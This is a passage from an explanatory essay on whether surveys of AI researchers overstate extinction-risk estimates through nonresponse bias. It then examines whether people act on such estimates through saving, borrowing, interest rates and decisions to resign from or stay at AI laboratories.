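| 1.5 times as high | 41% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Three times as high | 26% |

Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, and even a twofold one would have surprised him. His own range for the 40% was 30% to 50%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in either direction. He took that factor from the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry.

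The gap between academia and industry was probably wider than that. Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher, but that average includes industry. If a quarter of the invited researchers worked in industry, the rest were almost twice as likely to reply as those in industry. But industry researchers have direct reasons to ignore the survey, since they are busy and $50 means less to them. People's views about extinction give them no comparable reason to ignore an invitation that doesn't mention extinction, so 1.5 is still a sensible guess for the effect of opinion.

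One of ESPAI's best-known results, the 2023 median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question, would be lower if researchers who gave at least 5% were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If such researchers had replied at a rate of 17.3% and the others at 12.7%, only about half of all researchers would hold that view, and a larger difference would push the true median below 5%. The claim that a large minority of researchers put the risk at 10% or more is safer, because about three in ten would still do so if that group had been 1.5 times as likely to reply.

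### How selection can create a correlation

Suppose AI Impacts invites 4,000 researchers, half of them senior, and 40% of each half are worried about AI, so seniority and worry are unrelated. Junior researchers answer for the $50, whatever they think about AI. Senior researchers don't need the money and answer mostly when the subject interests them.

| | Invited | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
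| Junior, worried | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Junior, calm | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |
| Senior, worried | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| Senior, calm | 1,200 | 5% | 60 |

Among the respondents, 120 of 180 senior researchers (67%) are worried, compared with 40% of juniors. An analyst who saw only the replies might conclude that experience makes people more worried about AI.

The same reply rates could hide a real difference between senior and junior researchers. If only 18% of the senior researchers were worried, about 40% of those who replied would be, matching the juniors. ESPAI's finding that seniority had little effect on estimates could therefore mean that the two groups agree, or that senior researchers are less worried but the unworried ones rarely answer.

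Selection on both seniority and worry doesn't always distort the comparison between juniors and seniors. If worried people were instead three times as likely to reply in both groups (30% against 10% among juniors, 15% against 5% among seniors), 67% of the respondents in each group would be worried. The survey would greatly overstate how many people are worried, but it would correctly show no difference between the groups. A false correlation appears only if worry raises the reply rate by a larger factor in one group than in the other.

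Christiano similarly argued that nonresponse does less damage to comparisons between questions and between years. For comparisons between years, this holds only if the same kinds of people keep replying, but the response rate fell by more than a quarter between the last two rounds.

### The critics' case

Some critics object to who is invited. Mitchell told Scientific American that AI Impacts still leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish only at those conferences are not invited, and neither are laboratory staff who no longer publish.

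A commenter on Grace's post doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Christiano replied that the team had set out to survey machine-learning researchers and had not claimed that they were experts on risk. He thinks most of them have not considered AI's effects very seriously but find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. If Christiano and Dietterich are right, ESPAI measures researchers' first impressions, which are worth knowing but not based on study.

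The commenter's main objection was that unconcerned researchers probably didn't open the survey. They noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%, and recalled a computer science professor who thought ESPAI's results did not match the level of concern among the professor's colleagues. Grace asked why such an impression should be less biased than the survey. The question is fair, since the colleagues a professor talks to are not a random sample either, and they may not volunteer their opinions on extinction.

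Some researchers also suspect that effective altruism's views influenced the questions, because Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey and AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He noted that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey raised human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

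Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the five-outcome question, because the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment do not depend on that assumption. Van Erven's point applies to all four questions.

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money pays respondents, and Grace thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it. The team also preregistered its analysis, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. These are good answers to an accusation of deliberate slanting, but they don't address the milder concern that people who think extinction matters will ask about it, and that the question itself may give respondents the idea.

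AI Impacts randomly chose half of the respondents to rate everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. If an early mention of extinction raises people's estimates, the other half should have given higher estimates on the direct questions at the end.

### What the authors' checks can exclude

The worst-case method works well for people who started the survey, though it is useless for the whole invitation list. According to the FAQ, 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, the median for everyone who started would be the 47.5th percentile of the current answers, which is still 5%.

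About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them had answered and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of respondents giving it at least 5% would have fallen from 57.8% to 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%. So people who left after seeing the questions could have changed the results only a little.

Grace also argues that if the subject put many people off, more of them would have stopped partway through. This argument is weaker, because the payment gives irritated respondents a good reason to finish a survey that takes about 16 minutes. Van Erven took part despite his objections.

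People who never opened the survey are harder to study. The invitation did not mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier, widely publicised rounds. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and the response rates before reminders were all between 8% and 9%. She does not describe this as a careful experiment, and similar rates don't show that the same kinds of people replied. A MIRI logo might attract twenty worried researchers and put off twenty sceptics, leaving the total unchanged. Comparing the catastrophe estimates of respondents who received each logo would be a better test.

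In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One expected such research to encourage advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other expected it to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Judging by this tiny, informal poll, Grace writes, such reasons could account for about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she thinks this unlikely. If all of those people would have put the risk below 10%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the 51% would fall to 46%. But 12 answers are compatible with a true share of nearly half, which would bring the 51% down to 29%. People who explain a refusal are also probably more opinionated than those who delete the email.

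The AI safety community did not produce the median estimate of 5% by answering in large numbers. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and almost every AI safety researcher would fit that description. Even if everyone in that 10.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents did too. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions.

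This does not rule out a milder bias among ordinary researchers. Those who find the future of AI exciting may be more likely both to open an email about it and to expect drastic effects, good and bad, even if they have never studied the risk. They would raise the estimates in every group, including those who had thought little about the risk.

Grace and colleagues did the most systematic check, looking up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. The table shows the groups with the lowest response rates.

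| Group | Chance of replying, relative to the average | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61% | Same 5% median on extinction as academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant difference in HLMI dates |
| Asia | 84% | Earlier HLMI dates, 10% median on extinction |

The figure for citations supports Mitchell's suspicion that junior people are more likely to answer. But the effects on the average estimate are small. Women were about a tenth of the people in the samples, so even if their mean estimate were ten percentage points below men's, weighting them correctly would lower the overall mean by about half a point. Correcting for Asia would raise the estimates slightly. The paper defines this group as people in Asia, while the FAQ defines it as people who studied there. Only the FAQ's definition matches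 the groups in the published results.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suggested weighting the answers to correct for such differences, although he expected it to change little. Weighting can correct only for traits that the public information captures. Grace and colleagues found that most of these traits had minimal influence on respondents' beliefs about HLMI, so imbalances in them are less of a concern. But it also means that a sample could match the whole profession on every one of these traits and still contain too many worried people, because a trait like citation count is a poor guide to whether someone fears extinction.

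Grace and colleagues also point out that their 15% response rate is normal. They cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and around 10% was typical for invitation lists as long as theirs. This shows that the team recruited competently, but many surveys with normal response rates may be biased.

Comparing people who replied at once with people who replied only after reminders would also help estimate the views of the majority who never replied. In 2022 the response rate rose from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several reminders, so roughly half of that round's respondents were late. If the late respondents gave lower estimates than the early ones, people who never replied would probably have given even lower estimates.

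The other is to try much harder to get answers from a small random sample of the nonrespondents. If 240 of 400 such people answered, the worst-case range for the 2024 figure would shrink from 90 percentage points to 36. Paying those 240 people $500 each would cost $120,000, less than the $139,000 due to the 2023 respondents at $50 each. The FAQ suggests something similar. Money may not be enough, since Grace reports that an earlier offer of $100 if anything lowered the response rate. Grace gave no figures, and the commenter found the claim hard to believe.

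### Surveys whose respondents knew the subject

People who know what a survey or event is about can choose to take part because of their opinions, and their estimates are often far higher than ESPAI's. The median was 25% among the summit attendees and 50% in the Harvard audience. Kestin and Soares give self-selection as one likely reason for the gap between the Harvard audience and ESPAI. Selection is even stronger in Palisade Research's interviews with people from AI companies. SMARTmania reports that, by Palisade's own account, those who agreed to appear were mainly people with something to say. Even if selection inflates ESPAI's figures, hiding the topic probably kept the effect much smaller than in these groups.

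Telling people the subject when recruiting them doesn't always lead to high estimates. The call for the XPT also named its subject, yet the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was only 0.38%. An advertised subject attracts people interested in it, including confident sceptics, and the mix depends on where the organisers recruit.

Nonresponse could also have lowered the UCL survey's finding that 3.4% of researchers worried most about existential risk. According to AI Impacts, the survey's response rate was 4%, and the worst-case bounds on the true share are 0.1% and 96%. Rejecting ESPAI's 51% because too few people replied would mean rejecting the 3.4% as well.

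AI Impacts also criticizes the UCL team for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys and for not reporting any attempt to measure nonresponse. The second criticism is more serious. AI Impacts itself removed 23% of the replies in its 2024 round because it had invited those people by mistake.

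## Whether people act on their estimates

Giving a high catastrophe estimate in a survey requires no sacrifice, while spending one's savings or leaving a job does. If people with high estimates live like everyone else, that is a reason to doubt their sincerity only if a sincere estimate would change what a sensible person does, and many estimates would change surprisingly little.

### Savings

A chance of extinction over ten years is easier to compare with interest rates and pensions as a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year and the chance over ten years is p, then

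yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/10)

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade works out to about 1% a year. A 50% chance within a decade works out to about 7% a year rather than 5%, because each year's risk applies only if people have survived until then.

Suppose Nora is dividing a sum of money between spending now and spending later, and would split it evenly if she were certain to survive. Economists often assume that doubling a person's spending adds the same satisfaction however much they already spend. On that assumption, she should set aside s / (1 + s) of the money for later, where s is her chance of being alive to use it. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for thirty years.

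| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly risk | Share to save for ten years' time | Share to save for thirty years' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 47% | 42% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 33% | 11% |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate should therefore save almost as much for the next decade as someone who expects no catastrophe. The effect on pension saving is larger only if the danger continues after that. If Nora thinks humanity will be safe once it survives the first decade, her chance of reaching retirement is still 90%, and she should again save 47%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 50% should save much less, even for the near future.

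People who worry about AI may also expect outcomes other than extinction. Someone who thinks AI will probably take their job has a reason to save more. Maresca (2025) models households that expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. These households save partly because owning capital will be valuable when transformative AI arrives. Two people with the same catastrophe estimate could therefore change their savings in opposite directions.

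People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reviewed the evidence in an Effective Altruism Forum post in early 2023. In Malawi, people who gained access to a new life-extending AIDS therapy saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

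Nuclear war is the closest parallel to AI. A few papers found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and colleagues consider this research severely limited. The better evidence concerns personal risks far larger than 1% a year, so it doesn't show that anyone would respond to an estimate like Hubinger's.

Researchers could ask people for their catastrophe estimate and the share of income they save, but the table suggests that the comparison would reveal little at moderate estimates. A gap of three percentage points between people at 0% and people at 10% would be hard to find among differences in age, income and family. Only a group with estimates near 50% should stand out, and even its members might save normally because they mistakenly plan only for the futures in which planning matters. A losing card player reasons the same way when she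 assumes that the cards she needs are still to come. This is sensible in cards because nothing else can help her win, but Nora can enjoy her money before the catastrophe.

### Bets and loans

Ordinary bets, which economists often suggest as a test of sincerity, do not work for extinction. If Nora bets Viktor, a sceptic, that AI will kill everyone within ten years, she can lose money but never collect any. Viktor could offer her odds of a million to one without risk, so his offer would not be evidence of his beliefs either.

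A loan solves the problem by paying Nora first. Viktor gives her $100 now, and she repays him with interest in ten years if people are still alive. If the normal interest rate is 4%, he could turn $100 into $148 elsewhere, so he wants at least that much. The most she should agree to repay, if she could otherwise borrow at 4% only by promising to repay in every future, is the amount whose expected value is $148:

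repayment = 100 × 1.04^10 / (1 − p)

| Nora's estimate for ten years | Fair repayment | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $148 | 4.0% |
| 1% | $150 | 4.1% |
| 10% | $164 | 5.1% |
| 25% | $197 | 7.0% |
| 50% | $296 | 11.5% |

At an estimate of 10%, any repayment between $148 and $164 suits them both. This range is so narrow that ordinary concerns can eliminate it. If Viktor thinks there is a 10% chance that Nora will lose touch or refuse to pay, he needs $164 to break even, and neither gains from the deal. Many people also borrow at more than 5.1% to buy a car, so agreeing to that rate is weak evidence of a person's views on AI.

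A promise to repay $250 would be more informative. If Nora is not short of cash, it implies that she puts the risk at about 41% or more. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because she may dislike debt or doubt that she will have an income in ten years.

To benefit from the loan, she also has to spend the money, either on things she would enjoy now or on something urgent, such as AI safety research. If she invests Viktor's $100 at 4%, she will have $148 when she owes $164. She loses $16 if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't.

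Chow and colleagues make the same argument about borrowing from a bank, which doesn't require finding a sceptic. In their example, someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year borrows $10 at no interest, so the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing remains attractive to this person until the interest rate reaches 100%. They call borrowing money to give away "impatient philanthropy".

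People can also bet that others will become worried or excited about AI. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so someone who expects rates to rise can profit by betting against bonds. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of long-term American inflation-linked bonds would lose roughly 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. They report that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds, though they weren't sure he was still doing so.

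This bet pays only if investors change their minds while there is still time to collect. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff might reasonably make it, because investors would notice the change, but someone who expects AI to suddenly kill everyone has no reason to, however high their estimate. The bet also pays if investors come to expect an economic boom, so Christiano's position did not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

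### Interest rates

If enough people expected a catastrophe and spent their savings, lenders would have less money to offer and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate of people's spending. The number σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls over time. The term ρ measures how much they prefer spending now to spending later, and includes the chance of dying before they can spend later.

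Fear of extinction from AI raises the real interest rate through ρ, and hope of a boom raises it through g. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues assumed a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than many AI researchers thought or investors were badly wrong.

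The calculation is much more informative about timelines than about catastrophe. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the calculated interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An investor who is certain that AI will make everyone rich has almost as little reason to save as one who is certain that it will kill everyone. We therefore can't use interest rates to tell Nora apart from an optimist who expects AGI in the same year.

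Moderate fears would also be hard to detect in interest rates. By the Ramsey rule, a yearly extinction risk of 1% raises the real rate by about one percentage point. The 30-year American rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues attribute this mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Even if every investor had come to share Hubinger's estimate that year, the effect would have been half as large as that rise. A universal estimate of 50% within ten years would add about seven points and push the rate above 5%, a level it had never reached in their data. The low rates of 2022 therefore suggest that few large investors were so pessimistic, but they don't rule out a widespread estimate of 10%.

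Economists also disagree about whether expecting transformative AI must raise interest rates. In the models that Chow and colleagues examine, a higher risk of death always raises them, unless neither consumers nor investors see it coming. The effect of growth is less certain. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a newer model by Caleb Maresca has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls close to zero. If he is right, investors could expect AGI soon even when rates are low.

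Interest rates mostly reflect the opinions of people with a lot of money to lend. AI researchers and safety staff own too little of the world's savings to affect interest rates, so the rates can't show whether people with published catastrophe estimates act on them.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Career choices provide more direct evidence, and in September 2026 two people at Anthropic made opposite ones. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. The next day Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly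 agreed with Coxon, gave his own estimate and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but he did not resign.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a good answer to the claim that warnings about extinction are advertising, though it is incomplete because he still owns shares in OpenAI.

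The resignation is not evidence of a particular estimate. Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but "could" is consistent with a probability of 1% or 50%. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

Other researchers have resigned for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Alex Turner says in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that he left Google DeepMind after Google signed a Pentagon deal that he thought put no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that the company had become more siloed and its direction harder to influence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving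 systems despite safety risk*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. The number of resignations would therefore be a poor measure of how many employees have high estimates.

### The charge of inconsistency

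Many observers find it absurd that people help build something they think may kill everyone. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical about extinction, finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Laboratory staff usually reply that the risk would be the same, or higher, without them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained in a Palisade Research interview why he stays. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk, and he thinks the companies would carry on without him.

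On this reasoning, employees should ask how much their own work changes the risk, not how high the risk is. Suppose Iris, a safety researcher, puts the risk at 10% and thinks her work lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that is worth 80,000 expected lives, so she should stay. Her colleague Theo, who trains larger models, puts the risk at only 2% but thinks his work raises it by the same amount. He should resign, even though his estimate is a fifth of hers.

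The example may describe the difference between Coxon and Hubinger. Pretraining makes models more capable, while alignment research aims to make them safer, so two people who agree about the danger could reasonably differ on whether to stay. An outsider therefore can't infer an employee's estimate from that choice.

Nanda's two reasons partly conflict. If a company would quickly replace anyone who left, it might also replace a safety researcher, and the replacement would do much of the same good. His argument works only if he is better at his job than his replacement would be, or if the company is less eager to replace safety staff than the people who build models. Either is plausible. But Iris should count only the difference between her work and her replacement's, which may be much less than 80,000 lives.

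A second difficulty is that everyone at a laboratory can use the argument. If 500 people each conclude that their own departure would change nothing, all 500 stay, even though leaving together might force the company to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, excused his career in the same way, saying that somebody else would have done the work. NDTV's *The Insider's Warning* argues that laboratories have since turned this excuse into a strategy. Irving told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how far the race is a coordination problem and should "just slow down". A leading company can change the pace of the race far more than one employee can, so the argument is much weaker when a chief executive uses it.

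Resigning can also affect public debate, beyond the effect of the lost work. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the following day and prompted Hubinger's public estimate. The announcement probably influenced public debate more than four months of pretraining could have influenced Anthropic's models. But the next person to resign may get less attention, and a researcher who has left no longer sees what happens inside the company.

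### Other reasons for staying

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* describes three further arguments for continuing to develop AI. Some people think AI's benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 10% to 25% and also hopes for a world without poverty or disease. Others say researchers can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Many believe a less careful competitor would win if their own company stopped.

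People who make the first argument accept a high estimate and weigh it against other things. Whether a 10% chance of catastrophe is too high depends on how much someone values future generations, and on whether a slower approach would bring the same benefits later at less risk. The argument about competitors depends on what someone believes about other companies, so two people with identical estimates can disagree about it.

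Coxon's explanation suggests that high estimates and leaving may hardly be related. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt compelled to race, according to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*. If he is right, the more worried staff keep building for reasons other than low estimates. This is one former employee's impression, and he had worked at Anthropic only briefly.

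People may also stay for the money, or because their friends and reputation are at the company, and then find arguments to justify staying. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should distrust what she says because the company pays her. An employee's salary is a reason to doubt their claim that staying helps, but it makes their admission of a high risk more believable, because the admission could embarrass their employer.

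Employees can also try to change their company without leaving it. A copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 1,134 people had signed a public statement by employees of leading AI companies by 28 July 2026. They included 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and 267 of the total signed anonymously. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and people with quite different estimates could agree that development should be slower, so the list is a better measure of dissatisfaction than of fear of extinction.

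Some people with very high estimates take positions of influence. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover close to 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee that governs safety at OpenAI. Someone who knew only his position might conclude that he isn't worried.

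### Who gives these reasons

The Palisade interviews show which reasons people give, but not how common each reason is. The series over-represents safety staff, the employees who can most easily claim that their work reduces the risk. Engineers who build more capable models might give different answers, such as that they think extinction is very unlikely or have never seriously considered it. Surveys of published researchers can't show how common each reason is either, because they reach few laboratory staff.

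The interviews also included former employees such as Jeffrey Ladish, who told Palisade that he left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a higher estimate than Nanda and Hubinger, who have stayed at their companies. However, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives an even higher estimate if there is no regulation or slowdown.

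A higher average estimate among former employees than current ones would not show that working at a laboratory lowers anyone's estimate. For example, if 20 of a laboratory's 100 employees put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%, their mean estimate is 14%. If ten of the most worried employees resign, the mean among those who remain falls to 10% and the mean among those who left is 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether estimates affect careers, a researcher would have to ask employees privately for their estimates, what their work involves, and whether they think it raises or lowers the risk, and then see who had left a year later.
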